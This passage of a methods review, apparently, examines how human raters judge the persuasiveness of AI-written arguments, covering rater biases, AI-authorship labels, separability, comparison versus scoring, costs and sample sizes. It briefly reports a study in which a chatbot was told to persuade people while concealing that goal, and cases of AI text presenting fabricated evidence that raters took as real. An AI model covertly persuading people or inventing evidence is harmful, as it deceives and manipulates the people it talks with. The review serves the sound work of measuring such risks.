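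In both February cards, OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion involves more than persuasive writing. It also depends on how people personalise the content, how widely they distribute it and how often others see it. OpenAI did not mention the ceiling, but a test on which all the newer models score about the same is of little use for tracking progress.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which severe risks to test for and guard against. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that recent models had reached "medium" risk in that category. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The system card for o3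 and o4-mini, the first under the new policy, reports no persuasion test.

### When choices exaggerate a difference

A ranking can make a trivial difference look important because it shows the order of systems but not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose raters must choose between systems A and B, and they choose A in 52% of 10,000 independent comparisons. This result is very unlikely to be due to chance, so A belongs above B in a ranking, but its lead is only about 14 points on the Elo scale.

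The choice of texts can also affect the result. Language models usually select words partly at random, so the same instructions produce a different text each time. A rater may prefer system A in the first pair of speeches and system B in the second. A study with only one speech from each system on a motion would record a clear winner and miss this variation.

*Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024) measured this problem with summaries of news articles and conversations. For each original text, raters saw five pairs of summaries by the same two models and chose the better summary in each pair, or said they had no preference. Three raters judged each of 200 texts. On the 100 news articles, raters picked the same model across the five pairs only 46% of the time.

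That figure suggests the raters' preferences were far from arbitrary overall, because five coin tosses all give the same result only about 6% of the time. A rater with an 86% chance of choosing the better model in each pair would choose it all five times in about 47% of cases. However, some articles may have produced clear preferences and others almost none.

To identify the texts on which a comparison is likely to be reliable, the team developed a measure called separability. It estimates how easily someone could tell two models' outputs apart:

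1. Each model writes five outputs from the same instructions.
2. A computer program measures how similar each model's outputs are to one another, and averages the results for each model.
3. The program measures how similar the first model's outputs are to the second's, and averages those results too.
4. Separability is the higher of the two averages from step 2 minus the average from step 3.

Suppose system A's speeches about free buses have an average similarity of 0.8 to one another, system B's have an average similarity of 0.6 to one another, and the average similarity between A's speeches and B's is 0.7. Separability is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, so the systems are hard to tell apart. If the similarity between A's speeches and B's were 0.3, separability would be 0.5.

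Raters were more consistent when separability was higher. At a separability of 0.2 or below, most sets of five judgments were inconsistent, meaning the rater had preferred each model at least once. At about 0.4, fewer than half of the sets were inconsistent, and this held for every pair of models tested.

Ghosh and colleagues then recalculated the models' Elo ratings, giving more weight to comparisons with high separability. Under their formula, a comparison with a separability of 0.7 counts about 3.7 times as much as one with 0.2. The gaps between models narrowed, which suggests that ordinary Elo ratings had overstated some differences. The team calls this result a pilot because it had few ratings.

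The study used summaries by models that are now old, so its numerical thresholds may not apply to arguments. Tang and colleagues later found that ties depend more on the question than on how close the models' ratings are, which supports the broader point that some material is better for comparing models.

Separability measures differences in text, which may not match differences in persuasiveness. A decisive statistic might make one speech more convincing than an otherwise almost identical one, and speeches with no sentence in common might be equally convincing. Debate researchers who use the measure would have to check that it predicts whether raters choose consistently between arguments.

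Using only highly separable motions would create a different bias. If two systems make nearly the same case on most motions, those motions are evidence that the systems are similar, and removing them would exaggerate the difference. Ghosh and colleagues warn that filtering can introduce bias, and suggest either choosing separable texts more often without excluding the rest, or sampling from the whole range.

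## What biases the raters?

A rater is biased when something other than the argument consistently pushes their answers in one direction. Recruiting more raters averages out random errors but does not reduce a bias that most of them share. Head-to-head comparison cancels some biases, such as a rater's strictness, but not others.

### Prior belief about the motion

People tend to accept evidence for what they already believe and look for faults in evidence against it, which psychologists call biased assimilation. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each group found the study on its own side more convincing.

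In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2019) looked for a similar pattern in 67,315 written debates from the website debate.org. Other users voted on these debates by awarding points for conduct, spelling and grammar, reliable sources and, above all, convincing arguments. For political debates between a liberal and a conservative, the researchers tried to predict which debater each liberal or conservative voter would give more points.

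| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the side that wins more often) | 50.9% |
| Length of each side's text | 57.4% |
| Best set of language features | 59.6% |
| Whether the voter shares a debater's ideology | 80.4% |
| Ideology and language features | 81.8% |

A prediction based only on a debate's text must be the same for every voter. Because voters disagreed, such a prediction could be right at most 75.4% of the time. Knowing a voter's ideology was more useful than even a perfect analysis of the text would have been.

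This doesn't prove that prior beliefs caused the votes. Voters could see the debaters' profiles, so some may have rewarded a political ally whatever the ally wrote. Prior belief also mattered less when Durmus and Cardie looked at belief change. Among voters who changed their position after a debate between people of different religious views, shared religion and similar opinions predicted with 63% accuracy which debater had convinced them. Text length alone reached 61%. The two results are only loosely comparable because the debates and the kind of ideology differed.

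Raters' prior beliefs can distort both absolute scores and choices between opposing sides. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing motions that few people feel strongly about, as Wang and colleagues did, but the results may then not apply to contentious subjects such as abortion.

### Swapping sides, or arguing the same side

Having the systems swap sides solves part of the problem. Suppose system A argues better than system B by 0.2 points on the rating scale. Con gains 0.5 points because the motion is easier to oppose, and each rater adds one point to the side they already support. The systems debate twice, switching sides for the second debate, with three new raters each time.

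| | First debate | Second debate |
|---|---|---|
| A's side | Con | Pro |
| Raters | Two support Con, one supports Pro | All three support Con |
| Effect of A's skill on its lead | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Effect of the motion | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average effect of the raters' beliefs | +0.33 | −1 |
| **A's lead over B** | **+1.03** | **−1.3** |

A's average lead is −0.13, so B appears to be better. The motion's advantage has cancelled out, but the effect of the raters' beliefs has not, because different people heard each debate. If the two sides have equal support in the population, this noise is typically about 0.4 points for one pair of debates, twice the real difference between the systems. The researcher would need about 17 motions to reduce it to 0.1 points.

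If the raters only name a winner, A wins the first debate and B wins the second. The result is a draw, and A's small advantage disappears.

Suppose A and B each write a speech for Con, and every rater hears both. The motion's advantage helps both speeches equally, as does any point a rater adds for Con, so A leads by 0.2 with every rater, whatever they believe. Comparing speeches for the same side therefore removes noise that a side swap leaves in. Prior belief can still matter, because a rater who strongly opposes the conclusion may find both speeches equally unconvincing and call a tie.

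### Who the rater is

Raters also differ in the kinds of argument that move them. Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* with online workers who had completed a short personality questionnaire. The workers stated their position on an issue such as gun control or abortion before and after reading a balanced summary, a factual exchange from an internet forum or an emotional one.

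The researchers used a computer program to predict whether each person's position would move far in one direction, far in the other, or only a little. They scored the predictions with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Adding personality data raised F1 from 0.44 to 0.56 for emotional arguments, but only from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual ones and from 0.51 to 0.52 for balanced summaries.

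Lukin and colleagues' F1 scores show that personality helps to predict how people respond to arguments. The scores don't establish the paper's conclusion that conscientious, open and agreeable people are more convinced by emotional arguments, because F1 would also rise if agreeable people were unusually hard to persuade. The study measured belief change, so it is only indirect evidence about how personality affects ratings.

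If raters' tastes vary in this way, a panel with too many people of one type will favour systems that argue in the style those people like, in both scores and comparisons. Researchers can recruit a panel that resembles the audience they care about and report results by group. Robinson and colleagues found similar rankings in most of the groups they checked, but they grouped raters by politics, age and sex rather than personality.

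### First impressions

A rater's general impression can carry over from one stage of a debate to the next, and from one score to another for the same speech (the halo effect).

Suppose two rebuttals both deserve a 4, but the first follows an opening that deserves a 2 and the second follows one that deserves a 4. If raters score each rebuttal halfway between what it deserves and what its opening deserves, the first gets a 3 and the second a 4. The distortion can look even larger in a head-to-head comparison, because every rater might choose the second rebuttal even though the two are equally good.

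Raters don't always let one impression decide all their judgments. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 25 AI researchers compared persuasive messages written by language models and picked a winner on each of five qualities. One type of message explicitly calculated what the listener would gain or lose. By the published counts, these messages won 71% of their comparisons on logic and 60% on persuasiveness, but only 28% on emotional resonance. A strong halo effect would have made the three figures much closer. However, the raters were specialists judging messages rather than whole debates, and someone who listens to a 20-minute debate has more time to form a fixed opinion of each side.

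The surest remedy is to have different people rate each stage or quality. This requires more raters, and someone who hears only a closing can't tell whether it answers the opponent's case. Researchers can give such raters a transcript of the earlier speeches, but the first impression it creates may bias their ratings again. Wang and colleagues suspected that weak openings had made their raters harsher, and separate panels for each stage would have helped to test this.

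### Presentation order

Raters may prefer the first speech because it sets the standard for the second, or the second because they remember it better. Some may pick the one on the left when they can't decide.

Suppose 20% of raters always choose the speech they see first. The other 80% judge the speeches on their merits, and 60% of that group prefer system A.

| Order | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| A always first | 20% + (80% × 60%) = 68% |
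| A always second | 80% × 60% = 48% |
| A first for half the raters | 58% |

With random order, position favors neither system on average. This doesn't restore the true figure of 60%, because a fifth of the answers still contain no information about the speeches. We also can't tell from a single judgment whether a rater who saw A first and chose it thought it was better or chose it for its position.

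Researchers can estimate the bias by reporting the win rate separately for each order. In this example, the win rates of 68% and 48% differ by 20 points, which equals the share of raters who always choose the first speech.

Tossing a coin for each rater can also produce an uneven split. With ten raters, at least seven will see the same speech first about a third of the time. Fixing the split in advance, as Robinson and colleagues did, is safer.

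Order affects absolute scores too, because an average speech may seem poor after an excellent one. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a design that limits this contrast. Each of 7,996 readers read five paragraphs in random order, no two about the same political proposition. The researchers asked for readers' positions instead of scores, but the design would also work for scoring.

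### Length, fluency and a confident tone

A long argument can seem strong because it appears to contain more reasons. In the debate.org data, length predicted political votes slightly better than guessing, but it added nothing once Durmus and Cardie accounted for the voter's ideology. The longer texts may really have been better, as with Pauli and colleagues' rewrites. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would have to lengthen an argument without adding substance and show the two versions to different raters.

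Word limits help, but they also remove some of the credit a system deserves for choosing a suitable length. Adjusting scores statistically for length has a similar drawback. If a system writes longer speeches because it includes more good arguments, the adjustment will penalise it for them.

Fluency is a particular problem when researchers compare people with language models. Noels and colleagues cite a study in which models' arguments about US politics were generally easier to read and more positive in tone than people's. Raters may therefore prefer a model's argument for its style even if its reasoning is no better.

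De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, tried to limit this effect by turning written debates into audio. Both sides had similar male voices with a neutral American accent. Listeners couldn't see spelling mistakes or untidy punctuation, but they could still hear which side had the clearer sentences.

A confident or technical style can also make raters less careful. Raters in the study by He et al. reported that calculations gave a message "a sense of authority", even when they hadn't fully checked the numbers. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), evaluators compared one text by an AI with one by a person. Some praised the AI text for its logic while others said it had none, and some who rated it highly mistook fabricated evidence for real research data.

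He and his colleagues used a language model, not people, to test whether the calculations had to be correct to persuade. In one version of the test, the model accepted the proposal 80% of the time with correct calculations, 75% with irrelevant ones and 56% with wrong ones. Repeating the test with human raters would show how much of the effect comes from the argument looking mathematical.

Researchers can correct false claims before raters read the arguments. This works for comparing reasoning, but it would mislead a safety evaluator who wants to know how persuasive a model is when it invents evidence.

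### Emotional tone

An emotional story may persuade one rater and seem manipulative to another. One of Wang and colleagues' raters found a rebuttal "too mean", but some listeners might have enjoyed it.

In He and colleagues' study, messages written in everyday language, without calculations, won 61% of their comparisons on emotional resonance and 55% on persuasiveness. Messages with calculations did far worse on emotional resonance but slightly better on persuasiveness. This suggests that emotional appeal was not decisive in persuading these 25 AI researchers, but it doesn't show that they rated messages lower for it. Raters from another profession might have reacted differently.

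An average can hide a split between raters who score emotional arguments higher and raters who score them lower, so researchers should publish the distribution of scores. Telling raters to ignore emotion would make their answers more uniform, but it would also exclude one of the ways arguments persuade people.

### Knowing or suspecting that a machine wrote the text

Several experiments have given people identical texts with different author labels, so any average difference beyond chance must come from the label.

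In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* (Teigen, Madsen and colleagues, 2024), 199 people in the United Kingdom read short arguments written by GPT-4. In one, a woman shows her friend Robert a post recommending an invented stomach drug. Raters estimated from 0 to 100 how likely Robert was to take it. The average was 71.2 when the post supposedly came from an average UK citizen and 55.8 when it supposedly came from an AI. Describing the AI as trained on medical data raised its average only to 57.3. When the post was attributed to a doctor, the average was 76.8.

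The gap was 12.9 points for an argument about finance and 11.9 points for one about politics, though the politics result fell just short of statistical significance. The raters were predicting someone else's reaction, so the gap may partly reflect their belief that other people distrust AI.

Head-to-head comparison doesn't solve this problem, because each text can carry its own label. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people to choose which of two passages better matched a given style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one story in 99 styles, and the other was GPT-4's attempt at the same style.

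| Labels | Share choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

The label changed the result by 13.7 percentage points. Some of this may be respect for a famous author, since the label for human writing named Queneau. The researchers repeated the test with neutral labels, but only with AI judges. Labels may also affect judgments of arguments less than judgments of literary style.

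Belief change appears to depend less on the label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labeled the message as written by an expert AI or by a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The human label produced 1 point more change than the AI label (confidence interval −0.8 to 2.9). The study rules out a large effect of the label in this sample, but not a small one.

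Gallegos and colleagues found that the label made no significant difference to readers' beliefs or to how accurate they judged the message to be. The studies' different results may therefore not be due to whether readers were asked for ratings or beliefs. The studies also used different topics, wording and countries, which may explain the results instead.

In De Wynter and Yuan's audio debates, listeners who didn't know that an AI was involved changed position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for two groups who did know. Each group had only five people, though, so one or two unusually stubborn listeners could account for much of the gap.

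A much larger experiment supports Gallegos and colleagues. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Their support rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and hide that goal. Their support rose by 6.3 points, and they rated the conversation as more manipulative.

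This result raises a problem for studies that ask raters to judge persuasiveness, because those raters know that the text is meant to persuade and may read it more critically than ordinary readers would. The warning about concealment may have caused part of the drop, so a rating question alone could have a much smaller effect.

To reduce bias, researchers usually hide who wrote each text, but raters may still guess. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, 39% of readers who saw no label thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. In the chatbot experiment, at least 98% of participants knew they were talking to an AI even without a label.

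Researchers can ask raters afterwards who they think wrote each text. The answers are hard to interpret, because someone who dislikes a speech may decide for that reason that a machine wrote it. Assigning labels at random, as in these experiments, avoids this problem by measuring the label's effect directly. It also means deceiving some raters, and the researchers then have to tell them the truth.

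### Fatigue, inattention and raters who use chatbots

Tired or careless raters usually make systems look more alike. Suppose careful raters would give two systems average scores of 4.4 and 4.0, but 20% of raters choose a number from 1 to 5 at random. The averages become 4.12 and 3.80, so the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.32. In a head-to-head comparison, the same share of random answers would reduce a 60% win rate to 58%. The researcher would need roughly 56% more judgments to detect the difference as reliably as with careful raters.

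Careless raters can also favour one system by taking shortcuts, such as choosing the longer speech. Short sessions and a random task order help. A researcher can also repeat a pair at the end with the speeches in reverse order. Many changed answers would suggest fatigue or a habit of choosing by position, though raters may also change their minds about a close pair.

Attention checks catch some careless raters. Gallegos and colleagues excluded 124 of the 1,725 people they recruited, mainly for failing one. But passing a check shows only that a rater read the question, not that they thought much about the arguments.

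If a rater pastes the arguments into a chatbot, the answer is no longer a human judgment. De Wynter and Yuan found that their five human annotators called 24% of debates a draw, while each of the four language models tested did so in at most 4%. Covert chatbot use could therefore turn ties into wins. It could also increase label bias, which was 34.3 percentage points for Haverals and Martin's AI judges and 13.7 for people. Newer models may behave differently.

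A chatbot can pass most written attention checks and invent plausible reasons for its choice, so asking raters to explain their choices is less useful than when Habernal and Gurevych did it. Playing speeches as audio without a transcript makes them harder to copy into a chatbot, but also makes the task harder for honest raters. Supervising raters in person is more secure but costs more.

### When is disagreement an error?

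Some researchers treat disagreement between raters mainly as measurement error. They assume that a system has a certain level of skill, which rubrics, rater training and large panels help to measure more accurately. Others argue that persuasion always depends on the audience, so a rater's values are part of what the study measures, and averaging the ratings loses information about those values.

De Wynter and Yuan's five annotators agreed closely on the parts of a debate, such as whether a speaker gave relevant reasons and how strong each argument was (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on who had won (0.41). Someone who sees disagreement as error could say that "who won?" is too vague and needs a better rubric, while someone who sees it as legitimate could reply that the annotators recognised the same strengths but weighed them differently.

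The second view leads to different statistics. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) estimates each audience member's leanings from their responses instead of averaging over the audience. The features that best predicted how a particular audience would respond were usually poor predictors of an argument's overall popularity, so a researcher who looked only at the average would miss them.

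When a question has a right answer, two raters who disagree can't both be right, so their disagreement is easier to call an error. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 with help from either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser. The debate format improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% among sceptics.

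Whether an influence on persuasiveness ratings counts as bias depends on what the researcher wants to know. The effect of an author label is a bias when comparing two systems' arguments, but it is part of the result for a regulator who wants to predict how labelled political messages will affect voters. A preference for whichever argument appears on the left is a bias in both cases, because it doesn't depend on either argument's content.

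Raters' values fall between these cases. Suppose 70% of people who support free buses prefer system A's speech to system B's, but only 40% of opponents do. A panel split evenly between supporters and opponents would give A a win rate of 55%. A panel with three opponents for every supporter would give it 47.5%, so B would win. Raters in both panels may have answered carefully and honestly, so the researcher has to decide which audience matters before recruiting raters.

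## Which format is more reliable, and what does it cost?

A format is reliable if a second group of similar raters would produce much the same results as the first. To compare the two formats fairly, researchers have to test both on the same material, and few have done this with arguments. Much of the evidence comes from ratings of other things, including weather forecasts, animated gestures and paintings.

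### The same material in both formats

Toledo and colleagues had people judge short arguments singly and in pairs, then checked whether the results would repeat. They collected new judgments of 500 pairs a few months later, and the share of raters who preferred each argument correlated at 0.81 with the original share. For single arguments, they split the existing raters into two groups, and the groups' scores correlated at only 0.53.

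The gap overstates the advantage of head-to-head comparison. Each pair had about 16 raters, but a single argument could have as few as seven. With 16 raters per group, the 0.53 would probably have been about 0.7. The 500 pairs also came from a set that excluded pairs on which fewer than 70% of raters agreed.

*Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) reports three experiments, each run in both formats, on short texts written mostly by computer programs. In the comparison version, raters moved a slider towards the text they thought was better, and further for a stronger preference. The table gives Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly raters ranked what they judged.

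| Texts | Quality | Agreement on scores | Agreement on comparisons | Scoring trials | Comparison trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | Clarity | 0.54 | 0.72 | 300 | 300 |
| Wikipedia introductions | Fluency | 0.76 | 0.73 | 300 | 300 |
| Weather forecasts | Clarity | 0.50 | 0.63 | 484 | 1,210 |
| Weather forecasts | Fluency | 0.53 | 0.54 | 484 | 1,210 |
| Descriptions of pictures | Clarity | 0.47 | 0.57 | 896 | 3,136 |
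| Descriptions of pictures | Fluency | 0.68 | 0.65 | 896 | 3,136 |

Head-to-head comparison improved raters' agreement on clarity every time but made little difference to their agreement on fluency. Belz and Kow think raters found clarity harder to judge on a scale. If so, comparison may also help with persuasiveness, which is at least as hard to judge.

The comparison versions also found more statistically significant differences between systems in five of the six rows, but in two of the three experiments that format had far more trials. With equal numbers of trials on the Wikipedia texts, comparison found 26 differences in clarity and scoring found 19, while for fluency comparison found 24 and scoring found 27.

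Comparison helped most clearly with the differences between strict and lenient raters. For the picture descriptions, scores depended at least as much on the rater as on the system that had written the text. In the comparisons, the rater had almost no effect. The scoring raters had used a slider with no numbers, which probably made their habits differ more than a labelled scale would have.

In Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021), *To Rate or Not To Rate*, 100 people judged how human-like an animated character's gestures looked. Each person chose one video from each of ten pairs and also scored both videos from 1 to 5. The average of 12 raters had a reliability of 0.77 for choices and 0.62 for scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, about 25 raters giving scores would be as reliable as 12 making choices.

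That estimate is biased towards comparison, because the reliability measure lowers the result for scores when some raters are stricter than others, and choices can't show such differences. The measure also assumes continuous data, which a choice of left, right or equal is not. A measure of agreement between single raters that avoids this assumption gave 0.23 for choices and 0.14 for scores. Both formats led to the same conclusions about which animation methods differed.

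*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed matched test. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They scored each painting from 1 to 5, then compared the same paintings in pairs after a two-day break. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when based on comparisons (Kendall's W = 0.795) than when based on scores (0.697).

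Much of that gap may come from the amount of data. Each expert scored a painting once on each quality but saw it in about 24 comparisons, so mistakes in the comparisons had more chance to cancel out. When the researchers converted the scores into wins, ties and losses on the same pairs, agreement corrected for chance was 0.306, against 0.373 for direct comparisons. This advantage is smaller, and some of it could come from the experts already knowing the paintings from scoring them.

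Comparisons could not show where a painting belonged on the 1-to-5 scale. The experts' scores alone were also unreliable, since one expert averaged 2.30 and another 3.65. The team therefore used a few paintings whose scores the experts agreed on as anchors for the scale, and used the comparisons to determine the order. With the anchors, two statistical methods for turning the comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without them.

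In *Ranking Passages for Argument Convincingness*, Potash, Ferguson and Hazen (2019) write that comparison is often more consistent than scoring. Their study doesn't test this claim on raters, who chose the more convincing of two web passages but never scored one. It compares two ways of training a computer model on those choices.

### Stable rankings from raters who disagree

Low agreement on single items doesn't prevent a reliable ranking. If r is the correlation between two raters' judgments of the same items, the Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k raters:

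Reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the gesture scores, r is about 0.12, which looks too low to rely on any one rater. The formula gives a reliability of 0.62 with 12 raters and 0.87 with 50. If the alpha of 0.188 from the Persuasio debates is treated as r, the reliability is 0.62 with seven raters and 0.92 with 50.

The formula works because raters' individual errors cancel out, while whatever they share adds up. Raters also tend to disagree most about close pairs, and swapping two nearly equal texts barely changes a ranking. When Zhao and colleagues repeatedly split their five experts into two groups, the two groups' rankings correlated at 0.836, although agreement on single pairs was only 0.373. The ranking without one expert correlated at 0.975 with the full ranking, but that figure is bound to be high because the two rankings share four experts.

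Discarding pairs on which raters disagree can be a mistake, because a three-to-two vote suggests that the two texts are close, even though it is weak evidence about which is better. Potash and colleagues found that removing pairs with low agreement could make their model worse at ranking passages. Removing whole sets of passages in which the judgments formed a cycle worked better.

A stable ranking can still be wrong, because two large panels that share a bias, such as a preference for longer speeches, will agree with each other.

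### How much time does comparing save?

Comparing two items is often quicker than scoring each one separately. The people judging gestures took about 25 seconds to choose between two videos and 31 seconds to score both. Some of the difference may arise because the web page let raters play both videos at once only when they were choosing.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to online workers, with 100 people per task. Each person either estimated a number for every item or said which of two items had the higher number. The researchers then converted the estimates into comparisons to see which format produced more errors. For distances between cities, 17% of the direct comparisons were wrong, compared with 46% of those derived from estimates.

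None of the tasks involved arguments. The closest was rating advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, and there the benefit nearly vanished. Taglines have no right answer, so the researchers measured how often people disagreed, which was 29% of the time for choices and 31% for scores. The median time for the whole task was 251 seconds with choices and 342 with scores. These totals don't show the time per answer, however, because ten taglines make only five pairs if each appears once.

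One choice carries less information than one score, so speed and accuracy alone aren't enough to decide between the formats. A choice shows only which text is better, while two scores also show by how much. Shah and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of answers, comparisons give better estimates only when they are sufficiently less noisy than scores. They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers. No argument has a known persuasiveness, so a debate researcher would have to rely on a weaker check, such as how often raters give the same answer twice.

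In the painting study, by contrast, the experts spent far longer on comparisons (about 108 hours) than on scores (about 7 hours). Zhao and colleagues argue that comparing yields more from each expert, because one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's comparisons, not far below the 0.910 correlation between three experts' scores and the full panel's scores. But one expert's comparisons took about seven hours, while three experts' scores took about an hour and a half. Per hour, scoring did better, at least at reproducing its own panel's ranking.

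Raters of speeches spend most of their time listening. Hearing two four-minute rebuttals takes eight minutes, whether the rater then scores both or chooses between them.

### 169 euros or 3,673?

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues report a much larger difference in cost. They had people judge eight answers to a question about why listening tests are conducted, using the best and worst answers from each of four language models. Five people tried each format, judging the answers' honesty, comprehensibility and eight narrower qualities.

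| | Scoring from 1 to 5 | Side-by-side comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Items per person | 8 texts | 28 pairs |
| Answers per person (ten questions per item) | 80 | 280 |
| Average time per person | 26 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Average time per answer | 20 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Pay per person | €5.29 | €12.28 |
| Estimated raters needed to compare the models | 32 | 299 |
| **Estimated total cost** | **€169** | **€3,673** |

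Side-by-side comparison costs about 22 times as much as absolute scoring in this estimate, because it used 9.3 times as many people and each person spent 2.3 times as long.

Comparison took longer than scoring because everyone was shown all 28 pairs, although each comparison was quicker than a score. If each person had judged only eight pairs, with every text appearing twice, the task would have taken about 18 minutes, less than scoring. The study might then have needed more people, because each would have contributed less information.

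Some of the 28 pairs were also of little use for comparing models. Four compared a model's best answer with its own worst, and one of those worst answers consisted only of the letters A to E. Three of the five people who did the comparisons found the task tedious or exhausting, and some participants skimmed the texts. A shorter task might therefore have produced better and cheaper judgments.

The difference in the number of raters is harder to assess. Popp and colleagues based it on the size of the effects they had measured, but they do not explain the calculation. With five people per format, those effects are also very uncertain, and they acknowledge that the study is too small for meaningful comparisons between the models. If both formats needed 32 raters, comparing would cost €393, or 2.3 times as much as scoring.

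The study is good evidence that comparing every pair on many questions is slow, but it only weakly supports the claim that head-to-head comparison needs nine times as many people as absolute scoring.

### Choosing which pairs to judge

Each of n texts can be paired with n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 different pairs. Eight texts make 28 pairs, 16 make 120 and 32 make 496. Doubling the number of texts doubles the work of scoring them but roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

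This growth matters most when researchers want to rank many individual arguments. To rank systems, they usually pair only speeches on the same motion, so n is the number of systems. Two systems make one pair per motion, and four make six.

Raters don't have to judge every pair of texts, because the Bradley-Terry model can estimate the results for the pairs they skip. But a chain of comparisons must link every text to every other, because the model can't rank two groups of texts together if no comparison connects them.

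Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, used this to produce the Webis quality scores. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the arguments at random into k groups of equal size and arrange the groups in a ring.
2. Compare each argument with every other argument in its own group.
3. Compare it with every argument in the two neighbouring groups.
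4. Estimate each argument's strength from all the results.

With 32 arguments in eight groups, the researchers compare each argument with the 3 others in its own group and the 8 in the neighbouring groups. That makes 32 × 11/2 = 176 pairs, instead of the 496 needed to compare every argument with every other. An argument that won all 11 of its comparisons would have no finite Bradley-Terry strength, so the researchers add an imaginary opponent with one win and one loss against each argument.

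The method was tested on 20 sets of 32 arguments from Habernal and Gurevych's collection, in which five people had judged every pair. Each set was ranked using all 2,480 of its judgments, then ranked again using only a sample of them to see whether the sample would reproduce the first ranking.

| Different pairs | Judgments per pair | Share of all judgments | Correlation with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
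| 496 | 1 | 20% | 0.95 |
| 368 | 1 | 14% | 0.92 |
| 176 | 1 | 7% | 0.82 |
| 80 | 1 | 3% | 0.66 |

These correlations are somewhat inflated because the sampled judgments are also part of the full ranking. The percentages also overstate the reduction in pairs. The full set has five judgments of every pair, so the 14% sample still covers 74% of the different pairs.

Collecting judgments on new pairs was more useful than repeating judgments on the same pairs. The sample of 368 different pairs gave a correlation of 0.92, while four judgments on each of 80 pairs gave 0.86. The published total for the repeated design is also 368 judgments, but four times 80 is 320, so the comparison slightly favours new pairs. The 48 extra judgments are probably too few to explain the higher correlation.

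Gienapp and colleagues collected one worker's judgment on each of about 14,000 pairs of arguments, roughly a third of those available. They did this separately for logic, style and usefulness in a debate, at $268.54 per quality. They estimate that having five workers score every argument would have cost about $150 per quality. They considered comparison worth the extra money because earlier studies had found low agreement on scores, but they didn't collect scores themselves, so they were assuming this benefit.

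Even quick judgments take a lot of time in large numbers. Potash and colleagues had five workers judge each of 71,840 pairs of passages. At an average of 20 seconds per judgment, that is about 2,000 hours of work.

### How many judgments are enough?

Researchers usually choose a sample size that gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. They also choose a significance level, which is 5% here.

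Take the example in which system A gets a 4 in 60% of its ratings, system B gets a 4 in 45%, and all their other ratings are 3s. Suppose every rating comes from a different person and a different speech. The number of ratings needed for each system is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 170

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much the two systems' ratings vary, and 0.15 is the gap between their means. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number of ratings needed.

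Now pair the ratings at random, so that A wins 33% of pairs, B wins 18% and 49% are ties. A sign test uses only the 51% that have a winner, and A wins 64.7% of those. The number of decided pairs needed is:

((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.647 × 0.353)) / (0.647 − 0.5))² ≈ 88

Only 51% of pairs are decided, so the researcher needs about 173 pairs in total, which means 173 ratings of each system. Absolute scoring needs almost the same number, 170. The numbers are close because the two scores in each pair are independent, so pairing them adds no information.

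The result changes if the same person judges both systems. Suppose half the raters are lenient and give a 4 to 95% of A's speeches and 80% of B's. The other half are strict and give a 4 to 25% of A's and 10% of B's. The overall shares of 4s are still 60% for A and 45% for B. But because each pair of scores now comes from one person, a lenient rater's 4 for B is no longer compared with a strict rater's 3 for A. A wins 20.75% of pairs, B wins 5.75%, and the rest are ties.

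| Design | Sample needed | Speeches heard in total |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, each rater hears one system | 170 ratings per system | 340 |
| Pairs made from those scores | 173 pairs, 88 decided | 346 |
| Scores, each rater hears both systems | 85 raters | 170 |
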